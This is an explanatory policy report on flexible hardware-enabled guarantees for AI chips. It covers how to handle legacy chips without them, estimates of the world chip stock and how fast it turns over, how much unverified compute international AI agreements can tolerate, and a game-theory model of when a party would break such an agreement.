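# Managing existing AI chips during a transition to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

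## What hardware guarantees are and which chips lack them

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. It would let a chip's owner prove to outsiders what the chip has done, and it could also stop the chip from doing something that a law or treaty forbids. The proposal mainly concerns future chips, but millions of powerful chips without a flexHEG already exist and will keep working for years. Any government or international body that adopts the idea will therefore have to manage both equipped chips, made with a flexHEG, and legacy chips, made without one.

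### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in modern AI. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Huawei design competing chips. AI chips sit in servers, which also contain ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and a network interface controller, which handles traffic with other machines. Servers are mounted in racks. Nvidia's NVL72 system, for instance, puts 72 Blackwell-generation chips into one or two racks, with four chips per tray. A cluster is a set of servers wired together closely enough to work on one job.

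Large-scale training needs clusters because no single chip could finish in a useful time. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 54 days of training it covers amount to 864,000 chip-days, or about 2,400 years of work for one H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on far fewer chips, but still used 2,048 of them for 56 days. Frontier developers therefore need thousands of chips, and very few suppliers make them, so the chips are a practical place to attach rules.

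### How a flexHEG would check a claim

Suppose a developer tells a foreign government that it trained a model with less than 10^26 FLOP. The government may know roughly how many chips the developer owns, but that isn't enough to verify the claim. The developer could say that it uses 80 per cent of its data center to serve customers and 20 per cent to train models, while actually using all of it for one large training run. An honest developer could prove its claim by opening its code and logs to inspectors, but this would expose its trade secrets. Rival states may also have no inspector they both trust with that much access.

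A flexHEG moves the inspection inside the hardware. Its guarantee processor is a small computer next to the AI chip that observes the chip's work, checks it against a set of rules and signs the result with a secret key. The outsider receives only the signed result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a certificate that a model took less than some number of FLOP, without the true figure. A separate processor is easier to trust than the AI chip, whose design is large and proprietary. The designers of a small processor can publish every detail, and sceptical parties can then scan randomly chosen units to see whether they match the published design.

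In the more robust designs the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock, and they sketch how it could count FLOP across a whole cluster:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears stored data. Each interlock then gives itself a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
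2. As a chip works, its interlock keeps a tally of the operations performed.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its full log, with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced that data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log and, where both logs list the same chip, keeps the higher number.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and passes it back, a single running total would add the returned 3,000 to the original 2,000 and give 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The log would take only about 30 megabytes even for a million chips, which is small compared with the data that chips already exchange.

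The weak point is data from outside the counted system. A developer could train a model halfway on one cluster and then feed it into another as ordinary training data, and the log would omit the earlier FLOP. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for large inputs, or that the interlock accept them only after a delay. They estimate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per workload and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by stringing workloads together. A legacy chip has no interlock and sends no log, so its output would also have to enter this scheme as unexplained data.

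These guarantees mean little if the owner can open the case and rewire the board, so the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the connections between them need a secure enclosure, which is a protective physical casing. A tamper-evident enclosure reveals that someone has broken in. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when something pierces it, and reacts by wiping the secret keys and, if so configured, destroying the AI chip. The casing could surround one chip, a tray or a whole rack. Larger casings are quicker to design, but they hold more parts that can fail, and frequent failures are a problem in a casing that nobody may open. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in those 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne also concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures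 now available. They find it hard to estimate the cost per chip, which is what matters for cheating at scale.

The guarantees are "flexible" because their rules can be changed by updating the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device's own components. On ordinary devices, the manufacturer alone signs such updates. A flexHEG could instead require signatures from a minimum number of named parties, such as five out of seven states, so that no single government could tighten or loosen the rules for everyone. To ensure that owners install the updates, the processor could require a new licence every few months and block the chip if the licence has lapsed or the firmware is too old.

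### Verification and enforcement

A flexHEG can provide verification, which means proving what a chip did, and enforcement, which means preventing the chip from breaking the rules. In the running example, a verifying device signs a certificate once training ends, and an enforcing device halts the run when the count reaches 10^26.

The choice between verification and enforcement affects almost every part of the design. Verification is aimed at an owner who would cheat only in secret, so a tamper-evident casing is enough, provided that inspectors check it. Updates can be voluntary because the certificate shows which version of the rules the device applied. Enforcement has to hold against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, such as a state that has openly left a treaty, so it needs compulsory updates and a casing that disables the chip before an attacker gets through.

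Verification is less politically risky than enforcement. Petrie and colleagues argue that devices built only to verify would give states no new coercive power, whereas a global system of chips that enforce rules would have serious potential for abuse. They hope to limit that potential by requiring several major states to approve each rule. But verification depends more on knowing what hardware exists, because an owner can decline to produce a certificate, and the refusal is informative only to someone who knows the chip is there.

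### From the 2024 memo to the present

The idea comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The earliest public documents, from August 2024, focus on enforcement. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) called for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without ruining the chip. It predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 and claimed that the technology would remove the need for central chip registries and human inspections. But its description of what flexHEGs could do assumed that all high-performance AI chips contain them, and legacy chips do not.

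An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), followed the same month. It describes the architecture at more length and calls the guarantee processor by its earlier name, "secure processor". It also describes a proof of concept, then in progress, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and not meant to satisfy all of the security requirements. Private donors funded research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants to universities and small engineering firms, including TamperSec and Amodo Design. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) presented the concept as a set of requirements that a device must meet and split the question of feasibility into six smaller problems, not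 all of which had been solved.

The three-part report that ARIA commissioned, published in April 2025, is the fullest statement of the proposal. It widened the definition to make enforcement optional and treated partial and retrofitted versions as useful in their own right. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers uses between states. Petrie and colleagues also brought back the registry, expecting that an international body would have to monitor chip factories and record all powerful AI chips in a database to catch anyone who built a secret data center outside the system.

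As of late 2026 there is no public sign that any flexHEG has gone beyond a prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a working prototype that infers a chip's activity from fine-grained measurements of its power use, but this is some way short of the full design. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP that was in circulation by October 2025, called for a three-year programme of around $30 million to reach a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. A confidential project could be further along. Work on related components is also progressing. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports on a family of AMD chips for defence, networking and industrial equipment with a protective sensor layer bonded to the back of the silicon. This is relevant only to the enclosure half of the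 problem, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. Samples are due in the second half of 2027.

As far as outsiders can tell, no chips equipped with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are in commercial use, so every AI chip now running in a data center is a legacy chip.

### Degrees of legacy

Existing AI chips differ in how much an outsider can verify about their use. Some have no security feature that an outsider could use, so the outsider must rely on the operator's word or on external evidence such as electricity consumption.

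Many newer devices run only signed firmware. A feature called Secure Boot checks for the manufacturer's cryptographic signature when the device starts and refuses code that lacks it. A manufacturer could therefore add new checks in a later firmware update and expect the chip to reject home-made replacements. Secure Boot does not verify what work the chip then performs, however, and on devices without suitable defences, an attacker with physical access can get unauthorised code past the signature check by disturbing the supply voltage at the moment it runs.

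The best-equipped legacy chips also offer attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity, state or loaded software. Cloud companies and their customers already use it commercially. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE in which the owner of an AI model keeps it encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets agreed conditions. The machine answers a single-use challenge with signed evidence about its hardware and software, and a key server releases the decryption key only after checking the signatures and their freshness. OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an H100, which many data centers already own. Support varies with the chip's age. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location, and according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location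 tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company planned to support Blackwell chips first and was exploring ways to support two older generations.

Attestation resembles a flexHEG but falls well short of one. Petrie and Aarne think that attested software could serve for domestic regulation, or as a stopgap between states while better hardware is in development. But an attestation signature is trustworthy only while the key behind it stays secret. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also lists network and storage security outside the protected hardware among the things its design does not cover. Attestation lets a willing developer show that it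 ran approved software, but it doesn't stop that developer from running something else on the same chip the next day without attesting to it. No legacy chip combines an independent processor that monitors the workload, a casing that protects it from the owner, and rules that several parties control jointly.

A rule that covers only new chips leaves these gaps open in old ones. Suppose that from some cut-off date every new AI chip must contain a flexHEG that halts training at 10^26 FLOP. A company that bought 16,000 H100s before that date can still use them. At a realistic training rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the cluster passes the limit in about six months, and nothing in the hardware stops it. A verification rule would have the same problem, since the company could present honest certificates for everything it trained on its new chips and omit what it trained on the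 old cluster.

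## How many chips exist and how fast new ones outnumber them

How much the old chips matter depends on how much computing capacity they have and how quickly new chips surpass it. Most public figures for both come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### The world stock

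Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Most of the difference is probably because the May figure includes another quarter of sales, since the same article gives about 16 million sold by the end of September 2025.

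Not all of those chips were running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity sold was therefore not yet running, and a count of working data centers would have missed it. An Epoch analysis of June 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*, uses 20.2 million as the world's capacity on 31 March 2026, which fits a lag of one quarter.

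Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly estimates them from financial data. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware, divides it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is somewhat high for Hopper and about 15 per cent low for Blackwell.

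The figures for other makers are less certain. Epoch infers Google's chip numbers from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei's. It is least sure of Amazon's. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The estimates also leave out gaming chips, some smaller makers and anything sold before 2022. The 20 million figure is therefore best treated as approximate.

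Epoch converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Epoch's sales table implies values of about 0.3 for the older Nvidia A100 and 0.15 for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. A register that counted chips without weighting them would thus count a TPUv7 and an H20 equally, although the TPUv7 has about 15 times the capacity.

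The ratio is based on chip specifications, but real performance depends on the task. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that between late 2025 and late 2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which H100-equivalents don't account for. The unit therefore probably overstates how well old chips run agents compared with new ones.

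### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But this average includes the rush to buy H100s in 2023, and growth has slowed since. The stock tripled in 2025, and the more recent figure is the 2.6-fold growth just mentioned.

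Sales growth has also slowed. The new capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, appears in the accounts.

At these rates, the stock would reach roughly 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, makers sold about 13 million that year, and sales 2.5 times as large would add another 33 million in 2026. This extrapolation falls within the two- to threefold growth that Epoch thought likely in May. Google's chips alone added about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

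### Failure and service life

Epoch's total includes chips that have failed or left service. Epoch puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years and acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial. Counting chips that are no longer in use has made little difference to the total so far. Epoch's table lists about 1.6 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia and Google sold in 2022 and 2023. Even if all of those chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the world total would have been about 8 per cent lower.

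There is little good public evidence on how often chips fail permanently. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, which gives a crude upper bound. If each interruption had destroyed one chip, Meta would have been losing about 20 per cent of its chips a year. The real rate must be well below that, because some interruptions had nothing to do with hardware and a machine that stops can often be restarted or repaired. The run was also too short to show how chips wear after several years of heavy use.

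Owners may also retire working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. They have had little reason to do so lately. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026.

Rapid growth also means that most of the stock is young. At 2.6-fold annual growth, 62 per cent of capacity is less than a year old. This newer capacity will keep running for at least two years after a cut-off date if chips last three years, and for at least five if they last six. A government that waits for old chips to wear out should expect little benefit in the first two years.

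### The legacy share

Suppose that from some cut-off date every new chip is equipped with a flexHEG, that no old chip leaves service, and that total capacity grows by a factor of g each year. Call the stock on the cut-off date 1. After t years the total is g^t, while the legacy part is still 1, so:

legacy share = 1 / g^t

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
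| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6-fold (latest year) | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

If annual spending on AI chips stayed flat, growth in total capacity would slow to roughly the rate in the 1.5-fold row within three years. Epoch notes that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the same spending would add about 30 per cent more new capacity each year. Starting from a stock that has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, total capacity would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. The legacy share after three years would be 24 per cent.

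Retirements reduce the old chips' share by more when the total grows slowly. If 10 per cent of the remaining old chips left service each year and the total grew as before, their share after three years would be 22 per cent instead of 30 at 1.5-fold growth a year, and 2 per cent instead of 3 at 3.3-fold growth.

The formula describes the whole world, and the legacy share in a single country or company can be very different. If export controls keep a state from buying new chips, its g is close to 1, apart from what it can make or smuggle, and its capacity could remain almost entirely legacy while the global legacy share falls to a few per cent. For an agreement between rivals, it would make sense to run the calculation separately for each party.

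### A gradual start

The clean cut-off is also unrealistic, because makers would probably not convert every product line on the same day. Suppose instead that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and that 25 per cent of new capacity is equipped in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and all of it in the third. With the starting stock again set at 1:

| | Total stock | New legacy capacity | Legacy stock | Legacy share |
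|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | 1 | 100% |
| End of year 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 83% |
| End of year 2 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 60% |
| End of year 3 | 35.9 | 0 | 6.5 | 18% |

After three years, the legacy share is about 18 per cent, compared with 3 per cent under a clean cut-off. The legacy stock grows to 6.5 times its starting size, so a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would become about 130 million.

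The share of compute without a flexHEG falls every year, so a government that tracked only the share would see steady progress, from 100 to 60 per cent over the first two years, even though the amount of this legacy compute grew more than sixfold. The second year adds more legacy compute than the first, although twice as large a fraction of new chips is equipped, because the market has more than tripled in the meantime. In a market growing this fast, equipping the last product lines matters more than equipping the first.

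Slower growth leaves legacy chips with a larger share of the total but a smaller stock. With the same schedule and 2.6-fold growth, the legacy share after three years is 24 per cent and the legacy stock is 4.3 times its starting size. With 1.5-fold growth, the share is 52 per cent and the stock has less than doubled. The share is the relevant number if an agreement is meant to manage the balance between what can and can't be checked. If it is meant to address the risk of a secret training run of a certain size, the stock matters more, because new chips don't reduce the number of FLOP a legacy chip can perform.

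Similarly, delaying the cut-off from 2028 to 2029 would leave 2.6 times as much legacy compute in the world, assuming 2.6-fold annual growth. This increase is easy to miss because, if all new chips are equipped from the cut-off onwards, the legacy share three years after the cut-off is the same for either date.

### How long displacement at the frontier would take

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that chips with a built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. They allowed 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the previous one useless for frontier work. The first figure is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, though some sources say a major change takes three years. The estimate counts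 from when a manufacturer begins working on the change in earnest, and there is no public sign that any has.

The turnover part of the estimate uses Epoch AI's data on Nvidia computing power by chip generation. Total computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. At that rate, the formula gives a legacy share of 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. The decline of Nvidia's Volta generation matches this closely. Volta made up 93 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in the second quarter of 2020, when the newer Ampere chips first appear in the data. Its share was down to 11 per cent in early 2023 and 4 per cent in early 2024. So the estimate in effect treats an old generation as finished at the frontier once it has shrunk to between 4 and 11 per cent of the total.

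That makes it possible to redo the estimate for other growth rates, by asking how long the legacy share would take to reach the same 11 and 4 per cent:

| Yearly growth | Turnover | With 1 to 4 years of redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 to 2.7 years | 2.9 to 6.7 years |
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 to 3.4 years | 3.4 to 7.4 years |
| 2.3-fold (original estimate) | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
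| 2-fold | 3.2 to 4.7 years | 4.2 to 8.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.5 to 8.0 years | 6.5 to 12.0 years |

Growth since 2025 has been faster than the 2.3-fold rate, so the original range now looks a few months too long. Faster growth can't shorten the redesign, which accounts for more than half of the upper figure in the top three rows. If a manufacturer began the redesign at the end of 2026, its new chips would displace older ones at the frontier between roughly 2030 and 2034, assuming 2.6-fold growth. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data center projects of the late 2020s. Integrated hardware will almost certainly miss that date, which is one reason they take retrofits seriously.

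A slowdown in growth would change the estimate much more than the recent acceleration has. Petrie and Aarne already doubted that growth could continue past 2030, when AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Funding may limit growth sooner. Epoch expects annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year just as equipped chips went on sale, turnover alone could take eight years. That is longer than most estimates of a chip's working life, so much of the decline in older chips would come from retirements.

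Turnover could be faster inside the leading companies than in the market as a whole. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that pace the old chips would shrink to the same shares in 1.6 to 2.3 years. However, OpenAI can't outgrow the rest of the market for long, because it would run out of chips to rent.

Chips that frontier developers no longer want still have a large market elsewhere, since the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. Older chips can also still do large training runs after they stop being competitive. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could complete a run of more than 10^26 FLOP in 2031 if enough of the chips worked, even if leading developers were by then doing runs a hundred times larger.

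## How much unverified compute an agreement can tolerate

No register or inspection regime will account for every chip, so the parties to an agreement have to decide how much unverified compute they can accept. Unverified compute is capacity whose use other parties can't check, whether or not they know it exists. It includes undeclared compute, which appears in no register. The acceptable amount depends on what an owner could train with it.

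### From chips to training runs

Four numbers give the size of the training run that a group of chips can complete:

training compute = chips × FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Real runs achieve only a fraction of this peak, called utilization, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For a large run, 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), and 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.1 × 10^25.

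Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in 2025. 10,000 H100s could complete in three months a run one and a half times the size of GPT-4's. In the same time, 1 per cent of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok-3's. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, which was about 20 million, could complete a run of 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

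The formula fits at least one known case well. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for 56 days, which the formula converts to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

The result is still approximate. An H100's peak rate is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in 8-bit might get up to double the FLOP from the same chips. The actual gain is probably smaller, since DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic and the 16-bit calculation still gives roughly the right answer.

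The formula assumes that fast links connect all the chips, so it would overestimate the output of a hidden project that spread its chips over several buildings with slower links between them. Even if slow links reduced output by 30 per cent, however, 10,000 H100s would still perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than GPT-4's training took. Dispersing the chips among a few large sites would therefore reduce the threat only modestly. Dispersing them much further may be impractical. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie think that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

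Developing a model also takes more compute than the final training run alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. A secret project that had to invent its own methods might need several times the compute of its final run, while one that copied published or stolen methods would need much less.

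### The limits in existing proposals

The formula also works backwards, from a forbidden training run to the number of chips that could carry it out:

| Size of run | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a one-year run | 90-day figure as share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 | 0.002% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 0.02% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 0.2% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 79,000 | 1.6% |

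Existing proposals cover this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a set limit, which is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Defeating the strictest of these agreements would take a thousandth as much hidden compute as defeating the loosest.

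The strictest limit comes from Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so the limit should be conservative. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so evading the ban with a single permitted cluster would be hard. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the approval rule would depend largely on the honesty of whoever runs it.

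*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) has a much looser goal, which is to verify activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. It also defines "high-end" relative to the chips of the day, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. This would spare universities and small companies from inspection. The paper acknowledges that someone might be able to do serious harm with a frontier model on a small number of chips.

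### Share and quantity

These targets differ because some agreements need to limit unverified compute as a share of the total, while others need to limit its absolute quantity. The share matters in a race between rival states, and the quantity matters if the fear is a particular dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

Even a low percentage limit can permit a lot of compute, and the amount grows with the stock of AI chips. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100-equivalents. If the stock reaches 53 million by the end of 2026, as recent growth suggests, 1 per cent will be 530,000, enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. An agreement that tolerated 1 per cent would then allow a secret run more than two and a half times as large as it would have a year earlier.

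A hidden project's share of the world's compute is also a poor guide to how it would fare in a race, because no developer uses all of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A hidden project with 1 per cent of the world stock would have had 11 per cent as much compute as OpenAI.

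Even this comparison understates the problem, because OpenAI spent only about half of its 2025 compute on research and development. The rest went to serving customers, which a secret project would not have. If the same split applied in December, 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents would have equalled 23 per cent of OpenAI's research compute, and 5 per cent of the world stock would have exceeded OpenAI's entire research compute. Measuring each party's unverified compute against the research compute of its strongest rival would make more sense for an agreement about a race.

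### Why a fixed stock becomes more capable

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through better algorithms and data. Recent estimates of this gain vary widely, starting near threefold a year. At threefold, a result that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after, so existing chips could do more each year.

The table below applies this to a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today. It shows how many H100s would be enough to reproduce the capability in a 90-day run. It includes the two higher rates because the true rate is so uncertain.

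| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 5-fold | 32,000 | 6,400 | 1,300 | 260 |
| 10-fold | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |

The falling legacy share does not help here, but retiring old chips helps a little. If a tenth of them left service each year, the effective capacity of the remainder would still grow 2.7-fold a year at the lowest of these rates. Keeping that capacity constant would mean retiring two-thirds of the remaining chips every year.

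Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The project in the table would fall below this size after about 13 months at threefold gains, or after six months at tenfold gains.

These calculations assume that a secret project could use the latest methods. It might not learn of them if leading developers kept them secret, and some methods might work only at a larger scale. An agreement could also slow efficiency gains by restricting research into more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose, although such a restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. It is also unclear how much algorithmic progress would slow if researchers had less compute for experiments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this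 as an open question, along with whether blocking access to compute might speed up algorithmic progress.

If the requirement fell far enough, counting chips would no longer be a useful way to enforce an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that governments would then have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, with unclear chances of success.

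### Is it enough to govern the frontier?

Aarne and Petrie respond to the problem of algorithmic efficiency by arguing that better algorithms usually help large developers as well as small ones, so whoever has the most compute will probably continue to have the most capable models. Large developers can use those models to build defences against whatever the smaller ones produce. On this view, an agreement only has to govern the frontier as it moves and can let older capabilities spread.

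The argument works fairly well for a race. Suppose a secret project has a tenth of the leading developer's compute and both become three times as efficient each year. The project's capability improves, but the ratio stays at one to ten. If the leader also buys new chips while the secret project can't, the gap widens.

This reply is weakest for the most restrictive agreements, which stop the frontier from moving. If every compliant developer has to stay below 10^26 FLOP, a secret project with 80,000 H100s can exceed the limit tenfold in a year, and nobody who follows the rules will have a stronger model to defend with. Compliant developers would benefit from better algorithms too, but they couldn't use their larger stock of chips to stay ahead.

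For dangerous capabilities, the argument depends on whether defences can keep up. That seems plausible in cybersecurity, where a developer can use a strong model to find and repair software flaws before an attacker with a weaker model exploits them. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons. A better model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine, and more compute does little to shorten those steps.

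Aarne and Petrie partly concede the point elsewhere in the same report. They acknowledge that under a system that starts by banning all work above a moderate FLOP limit, algorithmic progress could eventually make work below the limit dangerous, and that older chips without flexHEGs will inevitably cause the same problem. They also want states to keep renegotiating the maximum size of clusters without flexHEGs, which would be unnecessary if governing the frontier were always enough.

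An agreement that could tolerate thousands of unverified chips while the best models were secure might not be able to tolerate dozens after one of those models was stolen. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement that bans training above 10^24 FLOP also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Just 32 H100s could do that much in 90 days. An attacker might need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of a protected system.

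### When breaking the agreement pays

Even if a party could get away with some secret training, it might not want to. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model from game theory to work out when two rival states or blocs would keep to an agreement. Each side can cooperate or defect, and once one side notices that the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too and both race. The model has four terms:

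- U(C) is the value to a state of continued cooperation, with the balance of power roughly as it is now. The model sets it to 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 2 means that the state would consider victory twice as good as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of human control over AI.
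- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, provided that no catastrophe occurs, if it is the first to defect.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of zero. The expected value of defecting is then the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning, and cooperation is stable if this is less than the value of cooperating:

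U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 as their example. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double it because a race without coordination would presumably be more dangerous and because lesser catastrophes also count. The condition becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1, so P(W|D) has to be below 1/1.35, or 0.74. A state would need odds of about three to one before defecting was worth the gamble. (A summary earlier in their report prints the assumption as U(W) of at least 1.5, but the conclusion needs it to be at most 1.5.)

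The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. The table gives the highest P(W|D) at which cooperation is stable. "Any" means that defection would not be worthwhile even if the state were sure to win, barring catastrophe.

| U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 1/3 | P(doom) = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | any | any |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 | any |
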